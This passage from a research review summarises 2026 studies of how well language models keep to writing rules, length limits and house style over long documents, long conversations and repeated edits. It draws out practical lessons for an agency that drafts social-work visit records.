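In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 19 models could correct violations of writing rules without having to find them. A program reported every remaining violation after each draft, and each model could revise up to eight times. The rules covered exact word counts, required and forbidden words, and the number and length of sentences.

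GPT-5.6 Sol eventually satisfied every rule in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 74.0%, and the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, reached 17.4%. Among the models an agency might run on its own computers, size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while the much larger Qwen3 32B reached 56.0%. Llama also did far better than three similar models when they all started from the same drafts, so its advantage came from revising well.

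In most failed runs, the model got stuck and returned a draft identical to an earlier one. Deleting the earlier conversation often produced a new draft, but it raised Llama's final success rate on a set of stuck cases by only about 11 points, to 22%. If a small model repeats itself, the system should probably pass the draft to a person or a stronger model instead of using up the remaining rounds.

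These results are encouraging for rules 1 to 5 of the visit record, at least with a frontier model, but they are less informative about whether revisions keep the facts. The length test required the model to keep certain words and phrases, but nobody checked whether the rest of the meaning survived. A model told to cut 40 words from a record could meet the limit by dropping the mention of the unopened letters, so the judge should compare every revision with the notes again.

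### A complete system, tested by its builders

*GUIDE* (Dalmia, Thoppanahalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a full checking system built at Centific, a company that prepares data for AI developers. The system turns clients' guideline documents into structured rules, and then into instructions, job descriptions and other working documents. Programs check each rule against a schema, a model judge scores its quality, another component looks for duplicates and contradictions, and doubtful cases go to staff.

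In August 2026 they compared it with the same model working in one pass, without these layers, on 120 real documents:

| Measure | One pass | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content | 15.7% | 3.2% |
| Duplicate rules | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Contradictions | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Rules that fit the schema | 93.2% | 99.1% |

The drop in unsupported content is large enough to take seriously, but the builders chose the system's thresholds using the same 120 documents, which weakens the comparison. The one-pass version also lacked every layer at once, including human review, so it is unclear from the figures which layer helped. The table's rows for duplicates and contradictions may count the problems the system caught, not the ones that were left. The full system extracted 3,896 rules, and its consistency check removed 117 duplicates and sent 113 contradictions for review, which match the 3.0%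 and 2.9% in the table.

On 300 rules that experts had labeled without seeing its verdicts, the judge had a precision of 94.1% and a recall of 97.4%, so a judge set up for one narrow task can be much more reliable than the general benchmarks suggest.

The system automatically approved only 29.8% of the finished documents, sent 52.0% for human review and rejected 18.2%. The main problems were missing rules and a tone that did not suit the intended readers.

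### What survives a human edit

In the last step of the loop, a person corrects whatever the checkers miss, including the tone. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, April 2026) tested how well people remove a model's style. Each of the 81 participants chose six kinds of personal writing, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some pieces alone. For the others, they listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft, and they edited the draft to sound like themselves.

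A program trained to recognize authors compared the style of the texts. Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation toward each participant's own writing, and slightly less than that away from the model's. But the edited texts were still 1.4 standard deviations closer to the model's style than to the participant's. Texts edited by different people also resembled one another far more than the texts those people had written alone did.

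The participants rated their edited drafts as just as true to their own style as the pieces they had written without help. They may have missed the remaining traces, or the program may have measured features they didn't care about. Each person's edited and unaided texts were also on different subjects, which could make them look less alike than they are.

Wedding vows are very different from case records, and an agency doesn't want each record to sound like the social worker who wrote it. The result matters most where a convention is meant to preserve a person's own voice. A witness who edits a model's draft may believe the statement is in their own words when much of the phrasing is still the model's. For a witness statement, or the "Views of the person" section of a visit record, it is safer to start from a recording or verbatim notes and edit as little as possible.

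Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, even though the model had worked from details they had just typed in. A reviewer who checks only tone would miss those errors, so the person doing the final review needs the source notes as much as the judge does.

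## Long documents: how compliance changes with length and how each method holds up

Most of the experiments described so far used texts of a page or two, about the size of a visit record. Professional work often runs much longer. Suppose Ada Okafor's case goes to court. If Ruth Lane uses a model to help, she could meet four kinds of length:

- long source material, if the model reads three years of case records before it writes;
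- long output, if it drafts a 40-page report;
- a long conversation, if Lane spends an afternoon on the case in one chat, with the council's rules in the first message;
- many rounds of editing, if the model revises the same care plan every month.

Drift is falling compliance with a rule as an output, a conversation or a series of edits grows longer. Even without drift, a longer document is more likely to contain a breach. If a model breaks a rule on 1% of pages, at random, a two-page record follows the rule throughout 98% of the time and a 40-page report only 67% of the time (0.99<sup>40</sup>). Evidence of drift therefore has to show that the breach rate per page, or per turn or edit, rises with length.

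### Long source material

The most realistic test with long sources is by Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTLONGBENCH*. They gave 11 models, none newer than early 2025, 11 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each task has a checklist, which experts designed or approved, of what the document must contain. A legal case summary, for example, must give the cause of action and the remedy sought. The scoring has three steps:

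1. A model goes through the draft and extracts whatever it contains on each checklist item. Ruan and colleagues prepared the same kind of list from a document by a human expert.
2. GPT-4o compares the two lists, item by item.
3. Precision is the share of items where the expert's version contains everything in the draft's version. Recall is the share where the draft's version contains everything in the expert's. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low.

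The scoring is strict, because a draft that gives two of three remedies fails that item on recall. These are some of the tasks, with average lengths and the best score by any model:

| Task | Checklist items | Source, in tokens | Expert's version, in tokens | Best F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of facts from legal transcripts | 41 | 187,302 | 5,155 | 7.9 |
| Summary of a legal case | 26 | 113,745 | 1,778 | 16.5 |
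| Report on a company's environmental and social record | 27 | 69,297 | 280 | 50.8 |
| Clinical note from a consultation | 29 | 1,304 | 479 | 26.1 |
| Description of a protein | 5 | 111 | 274 | 10.3 |

The statement of facts has the longest source, the longest output and the most checklist items, and it has the lowest scores. But source length explains little across the tasks as a whole. The company reports have over 600 times as much source text as the protein descriptions, and the best score is about five times as high. Some of the trouble with the legal transcripts may also be mechanical. Several of the models could take in only about 128,000 tokens at once, so an average file would not have fitted. (Elsewhere the paper puts the average at 70,000 tokens, which would have.)

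The models wrote something for more than 67% of the checklist items, but the best average F1 across all tasks was 26.8. A long report can therefore have an entry for most of what a template requires and still get most of those entries wrong. The checklists cover content, so these scores don't measure headings or tone.

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues) provides the clearest evidence of how source length affects compliance with a rule about form. It tested how well 26 models write to a set length. Scores fell by 13.6 points out of 100 when the source grew from 1,000 to 8,000 words, although the rule in the prompt stayed the same.

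### Long output

Xiao and colleagues, whose test of Associated Press style showed how much scores depend on the judge, ran that task and six others at four output lengths. The others include writing a biography from a list of facts, reporting on sales figures and repairing code. The newest models date from spring 2025. These are average scores out of 100 for all seven tasks:

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
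|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 42.3 |
| o3-mini | 62.1 | 56.1 | 43.0 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 50.3 | 37.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.6 | 46.9 | 33.9 | 25.1 |

DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, lost a third of its score between the shortest and longest tasks, and GPT-4o lost more than half. Like real long documents, the longer tasks also gave the models more to keep track of, such as more facts to include and more faulty lines to repair. The decline therefore combines the effect of these extra demands with the effect of writing at length.

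No model scored above 32 on Associated Press style. That score is the harmonic mean of style and coverage of the facts, so an article with 90% of the facts and 20% of the marks for style would score about 33. The score shows how badly the models followed the stylebook, but it averages the four article lengths, so it doesn't show whether they did worse in longer articles.

Xiao and colleagues also classified 1,233 failures by one model, Qwen3 32B with thinking on. GPT-5 proposed the labels and people checked them. In 30% of the failures, the model did the easy parts of a prompt and ignored the harder constraints. In another 17%, it never stopped reasoning and ran out of room for its answer. Only 14% were drift, where the model followed instructions less well as the output went on. If other models are similar, many breaches in long documents would appear from the first page, and a short trial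 would reveal them.

#### Writing to a set length

Length limits are a special case because the rule is about length itself. Zhang and colleagues asked for between 16 and 8,192 words, and worded each request as an exact target, a maximum or a minimum. If *d* is the difference between the words written and the words requested, divided by the words requested, the score for an exact target is

100 × e<sup>5*d*</sup> if the text is too short, and 100 × e<sup>−2*d*</sup> if it is too long

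A model asked for 1,000 words scores 61 if it writes 900 and 82 if it writes 1,100. The formula penalizes long answers less because a reader can cut them, but a court with a word limit would consider the longer document worse.

Zhang and colleagues found that 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60 when given exact length targets, and the best, o3-mini, averaged 75.4. At 4,096 words and above, no model scored consistently above 40. Models did much better with maximum lengths, and 19 of them averaged above 90. This is encouraging for the 600-word limit on the visit record and the 9,000-word limit on a Supreme Court petition, which are both maximums. But a model can stay under a maximum by writing too little, and these scores don't measure what it left out.

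The models also did poorly when asked how many words they had just written. They tended to exceed short targets and report a count that was too low, and to fall short of long targets and report a count that was too high. An agency should never accept a word count from the model that wrote the text. The Supreme Court's certificate of word count, for instance, needs a figure from a word processor.

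#### Sections that never appear

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) tested much longer documents, of up to 500 sections. The models were older, and included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and several small open-weight models. In one test, chosen sections had to begin with a given letter, include a given keyword and keep to a given theme. The 500-section version had 100 such sections, and no model got more than 40 of them right. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 sections than when asked for 200.

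Much of this probably comes from models not writing the sections at all. In a separate test, the models had to write a story of about 20,000 words in 100 sections. Over five attempts, GPT-4o mini averaged 7 sections, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 and DeepSeek-V3 about 21. Some models stopped early with a line like "I hope these sections are helpful", and others wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last. A program can detect both faults by counting headings, so they are less dangerous than a slow change in tone.

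Repeated attempts also varied a great deal in length. For GPT-4o mini, the standard deviation was 34% of the average. He and colleagues point out that consistent length can mislead too, because a model that always stops at 900 words has very stable output. An agency testing a long template should run it several times on the same notes and check how many sections each run completed, as well as how much the runs differ.

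Newer models handle long documents better. In the LIFT benchmark, described earlier, GPT-5.5 followed nearly all of its section rules across whole documents. The compliance levels in these older tests are therefore a poor guide to a frontier model of late 2026. They are more relevant to an agency that runs a small model on its own computers.

### Long conversations

Unlike a single long output, a conversation includes other people's requests. Kruthof found that models could restate the constraints of a research brief while their proposals departed from them. Length seems to have had little to do with it, since the conversations had only six turns and never filled more than 6.3% of a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The departures also came early. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite under pressure, the share of proposals with at least one stretched or broken constraint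 rose from 42% after the first turn to 79% after the second, but only to 87% by the fifth. For GPT-5.4, the share never went above 21%.

Adherence fell more when users asked for changes than when they only typed "Continue". On a scale of 0 to 4, it averaged 3.77 for a single reply, 3.66 with "Continue", and 3.45 with requests to make the proposal more novel or to add components. A social worker who keeps asking for a "fuller" or "warmer" record may therefore reduce compliance more than one who has a long chat about something else.

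#### Fifty turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested length more directly, with 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. The rules came from real conversations with chatbots. Any that models tend to satisfy without being told were removed, so the remaining rules resemble those that oppose a trained habit. A model judge decided whether each reply satisfied every rule in force. It had agreed with the intended label for about 94% of test answers.

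| How the rules arrived | Average fall from turn 1 to turn 50, in points | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26 | Up to 12 |
| Three rules at the start | 38 | 25 |
| One rule at the start, two added later | 63 | 40 |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27 | 9 |

The third row overstates drift because a reply at turn 1 had to satisfy one rule and a reply at turn 50 had to satisfy three. The first two rows don't have this problem, but the models may have lost access to the rules, which were in the first turn, because the program dropped the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. The last row is more reliable evidence of drift because accuracy fell even though the rules in force were never more than about 15 turns back.

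When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to roughly its starting level, then fell faster than it had the first time. Canaverde and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and one small hosted one, so their averages are probably worse than a frontier model's would be.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found far less drift in October. They gave seven models one rule to follow throughout the conversation, such as "all responses in exactly three bullet points", and then made requests that invited a different kind of answer. On average, 90.9% of replies satisfied both the rule and the request at turn 3, and 90.0% did at turn 12. DeepSeek V4 Flash never failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 62.4% and lost 10 points between the first and last checks, while the average for the other six models barely changed.

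The two studies differ in length, model strength and choice of rules, any of which could explain the gap. Twelve turns may be too few. Zhu and Yuan, like Kruthof, found that forgetting is rarely the cause of failures. In 88.6% of the failures they examined, the model could still state the rule when asked in a separate copy of the conversation.

#### Loose rules and exact ones

A long working session can also change a model's register. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent, mostly on software. At various points they copied the session, gave the copy an unrelated question or a small formatting task, and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they gave the same model the same question or task after meaningless filler text of equal length.

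When asked for its favorite programming language, a model tended to reply that it had no preferences after filler, but might answer "Python" and give reasons after a real session. Sessions from unrelated projects had much the same effect, so the cause seems to be working content in general and not length alone. The change was usually present at the earliest checkpoints and did not grow steadily after that.

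Four formatting tasks are the most useful part for binding conventions. Ding and colleagues gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6 late in one long session:

| Instruction | Length of reply, compared with filler | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| One word, yes or no | 1.0 times | Nothing |
| An exact string of JSON | 1.0 times | Nothing |
| One computer command, with no introduction and no Markdown | 13.8 times | The reply became much wordier |
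| One sentence | 0.8 times | The subject shifted to the session's own topic |

The model still followed the two instructions that specified every character, but not the two that left it some freedom. This is thin evidence, from one model at one point in one session, but it is plausible. An instruction to write in plain, neutral language leaves a lot of room for the register to change, while rule 8 of the visit record, which prescribes the words "No information recorded", leaves none. Agencies should probably replace loose rules with exact wording where they can, particularly for work that staff do in long chats.

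The size of the register change is uncertain, because five model judges disagreed even about its average direction across the whole collection. The change also varies widely among newer models. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points on a scale of 0 to 3, GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. Many of the newer models stayed near full marks on strict formats.

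### Many rounds of editing

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how a document changes when a model edits it repeatedly. They took real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and computer code, and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. One instruction might split a charity's ledger into a file for each type of expense, and the other would merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original. After each pair, a program compared the result with the starting document and scored the similarity from 0 to 100.

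The model received each instruction in a new request with the current files, so the results don't depend on a long conversation. After ten pairs, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. These three leading models of early 2026 had damaged about a quarter of each document on average. The average loss across all 19 models was about half.

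Length made this worse in two ways. GPT-5.4's scores depended on the size of the document, and the differences grew with each edit:

| Size of document | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

In a longer run of 100 edits, GPT-5.4 fell to 58.7, with no sign of leveling off.

Losses came in sudden drops rather than gradually. GPT-5.4 had at least one drop of 10 points or more in 55% of runs, and these drops accounted for about 81% of its total losses. Since the other 45% of runs had no such drop, finding one edited document intact is weak evidence that the next one will be. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to spot.

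#### Damaged content and lost style

These scores measure damage to content. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each field that breaks a document into its parts, such as a recipe's ingredients, quantities and steps, and compares the parts. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but writing the amount as 0.2 kilograms or reordering the ingredients doesn't change it.

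Suppose a model revises Okafor's care plan ten times. A scorer of this kind would detect "twice a day" becoming "once a day". But if the model changed the past tense to the present and turned the paragraphs into bullets while keeping every fact the same, the plan would get full marks and still breach the council's rules. A plan can also have perfect headings and the wrong dose. The finding that a quarter of the content went wrong therefore doesn't show how much style a document loses, and the two would need separate tests.

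The test is also harsher than most office editing. The models found splitting and merging a whole document much harder than changing wording locally, and each round trip had two steps that could go wrong. Laban and colleagues also gave the models 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unneeded documents. Without these, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8, so it may help to attach only the files that an edit requires. Models are also improving quickly. The version of GPT-4o that they tested, from November 2024, predates GPT-5.4 by about 16 months and scored 14.7.

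### How each method holds up

#### Rules in the prompt

The results above for long outputs and conversations all apply to this method, because the models had little guidance beyond the rules in the prompt. Compliance fell with length in most tests, though by very different amounts. The rule is usually still in the model's context, so a larger context window is unlikely to help much. Xiao and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 models with versions built to read a million tokens. The long-context versions did slightly better up to 4,000 tokens of output but worse at 8,000.

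#### Repeated reminders

Reminders help some models. Kruthof had models review the brief after the second and fourth turns. Among runs where the model could restate the brief, the share with a stretched or broken constraint fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3 235B, but hardly changed for Llama 3.3 70B (93% to 92%) or Gemini 3.1 Pro (25% both times). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell from 99% to 87%, which probably understates the benefit because a limit on output length cut off many of Sonnet's final proposals. Among the complete proposals, the share fell from 26 of 26 to 11 of 20.

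Zhu and Yuan report that a structured reminder recovered up to 24.4 points on rules that never changed. Ding and colleagues found that one exchange of about 78 tokens, with a reminder of the assistant's role and an example of the format, restored the original register in nearly all the models they measured. On four other formats, it raised compliance by 8.1 points, but a dummy exchange of the same shape without the reminder did just as well. Reminders may therefore work partly by interrupting the session.

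A reminder takes almost no effort, so it is worth including before each request for a document. But these tests all involved conversations, and nobody can remind a model partway through a 40-page report that it writes in a single reply.

#### Writing section by section

The case for writing a long document section by section is an inference, because none of the length studies in this section compared it with writing the document in one go. Each output would be short, in the range where models comply best, and the rules would be right beside the text they govern. A program that works through the list of headings would also prevent missing sections. LIFT's results on rules for single sections also suggest that this approach would help.

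He et al. offer some indirect support for requesting each section separately. They tracked how strongly a small model's attention fell on the rules in the prompt. Attention is the part of the network that weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Attention to the rules rose briefly at the start of each new section, but in one run of a 40-section diary these peaks stopped after about 1,500 tokens and the model began to repeat itself. A separate request for each section would force a fresh start, although He et al. describe the pattern only as a correlation.

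Besides the problem with whole-document limits noted earlier, this method has the weakness that the model may repeat in section 9 what it wrote in section 2. If each request includes the full draft and lets the model return a new version, the process becomes a series of edits like those Laban and colleagues tested. Those edits damaged the documents even though each one used a fresh request. The program should therefore prevent the model from changing finished sections and add only the new one.

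#### Grammars

A mask works the same way at token 50,000 as at token 5, so in principle a grammar's guarantee doesn't weaken with length. This too is mostly inferred from how the method works. The guarantee holds only if the output reaches its end, which matters more in long documents because a report could hit the provider's output limit on page 30.

The closest direct test is a method by He and colleagues that steers the model's token scores without a full grammar:

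1. It blocks the token that ends the document until the last section has begun, along with closing phrases such as "I hope these".
2. When a section reaches its target length, it waits for the end of a sentence and then strongly raises the scores of the tokens in the next heading.
3. If no pause comes within about 100 tokens, it raises them anyway.

This method raised Qwen2.5 7B's average output from 445 words to 15,651, against a target of 20,000. Lengths varied across repeated attempts by 14% of the new average. A model judge rated the stories as highly as the much shorter originals, and generation slowed by about a tenth. The paper's abstract gives a 148% improvement over the "base model", but this figure matches the comparison with a different model, LongWriter 8B.

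The main results cover sections, length and general quality. They don't show that the prose in the 90th section followed a rule about wording as well as the prose in the first, and neither the method nor a grammar would ensure that it did.

#### Fine-tuning and training for long output

In theory, fine-tuning for house style has an advantage in long documents because the style is in the weights, so it cannot fall out of the context window or lose influence as newer text accumulates. But the clearest success described earlier, with novelists' styles, used passages of at most 450 words, and none of the length studies tested a model trained on one agency's documents. A model trained only on two-page records may well stop after two pages or lose the style beyond them, so an agency that wants 40-page reports should include some in its training data.

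Training for long output has been tested more, through LongWriter, a pair of 2024 models trained to write more than 10,000 words. Zhang and colleagues found that, for targets of 8,192 words, the two models scored 22 and 32 points higher on length than the models they were built from. But averaged over all exact targets, the Llama version scored 31.9, compared with 38.1 for the original, because it had become worse at other lengths.

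The LongWriter models can write longer documents, but they followed other rules poorly. In the 100-section story test by He and colleagues, LongWriter 8B wrote 6,320 words and the original Llama wrote 350. But LongWriter got only 32.6% of sections right in a programming task where Llama got 92.4%, and it failed the test of letters, keywords and themes at every length. LongWriter GLM4 9B, which Xiao and colleagues tested, scored 14.6 on Associated Press style, among the lowest of any model. Both LongWriter models are small and old, and newer training may avoid the trade-off. Even so, a supplier's claim that a model can write 10,000 words isn't evidence that it will follow the template throughout.

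#### Checking and repairing

A program that checks dates, headings or banned words is as accurate on page 40 as on page 1. A model judge raises more false alarms on longer documents because they require more checks. A report with 40 sections and eight rules for each needs 320. Judging one section at a time should keep each check easy, but it doesn't reduce the number of checks.

Repair is the larger risk. None of these studies ran a full check-and-repair loop on long documents, but the results from Laban and colleagues apply to any loop in which the model rewrites the whole document each round. The model could damage a tenth of a long document while fixing a heading. Giving it tools doesn't solve this by itself. With tools for reading and writing files and running code, GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 68.3, slightly lower than without them, partly because the models often rewrote whole files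 anyway.

A safer loop would send the model only the section with the violation, then have a program put the corrected section back and confirm that nothing else changed. A person or program still has to check the corrected section's facts against the source notes. Each check should use the original notes, since comparing each draft only with the last one would let small errors build up.

#### The methods side by side

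| Method | What it guarantees | Known effect of length | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Nothing | Compliance usually falls as outputs and conversations grow, though several 2026 models held steady for 12 turns | Strong on direction, weak on the size of the fall in current frontier models |
| Repeated reminders | Nothing | Restore compliance in some models and barely affect others | Moderate for conversations, none for a single long output |
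| Writing section by section | That every section exists, if a program makes the requests | Should avoid much of the decline, except for rules that cover the whole document | Inference |
| Grammar | Headings, order and closed lists, if the output reaches its end | None on the structure; the prose can still drift | Strong from the mechanism, with one direct test of a related method on small models |
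| Fine-tuning for house style | Nothing | Unknown beyond short texts | Inference |
| Training for long output | Nothing | Longer documents, often with worse compliance | Moderate, from small models of 2024 |
| Checking with a program | Detection of every breach the code covers | None on accuracy | Strong from the mechanism |
| Checking with a model judge, then repair | Nothing | More false alarms, and more damage if the model rewrites the whole document | Indirect, from repeated editing |
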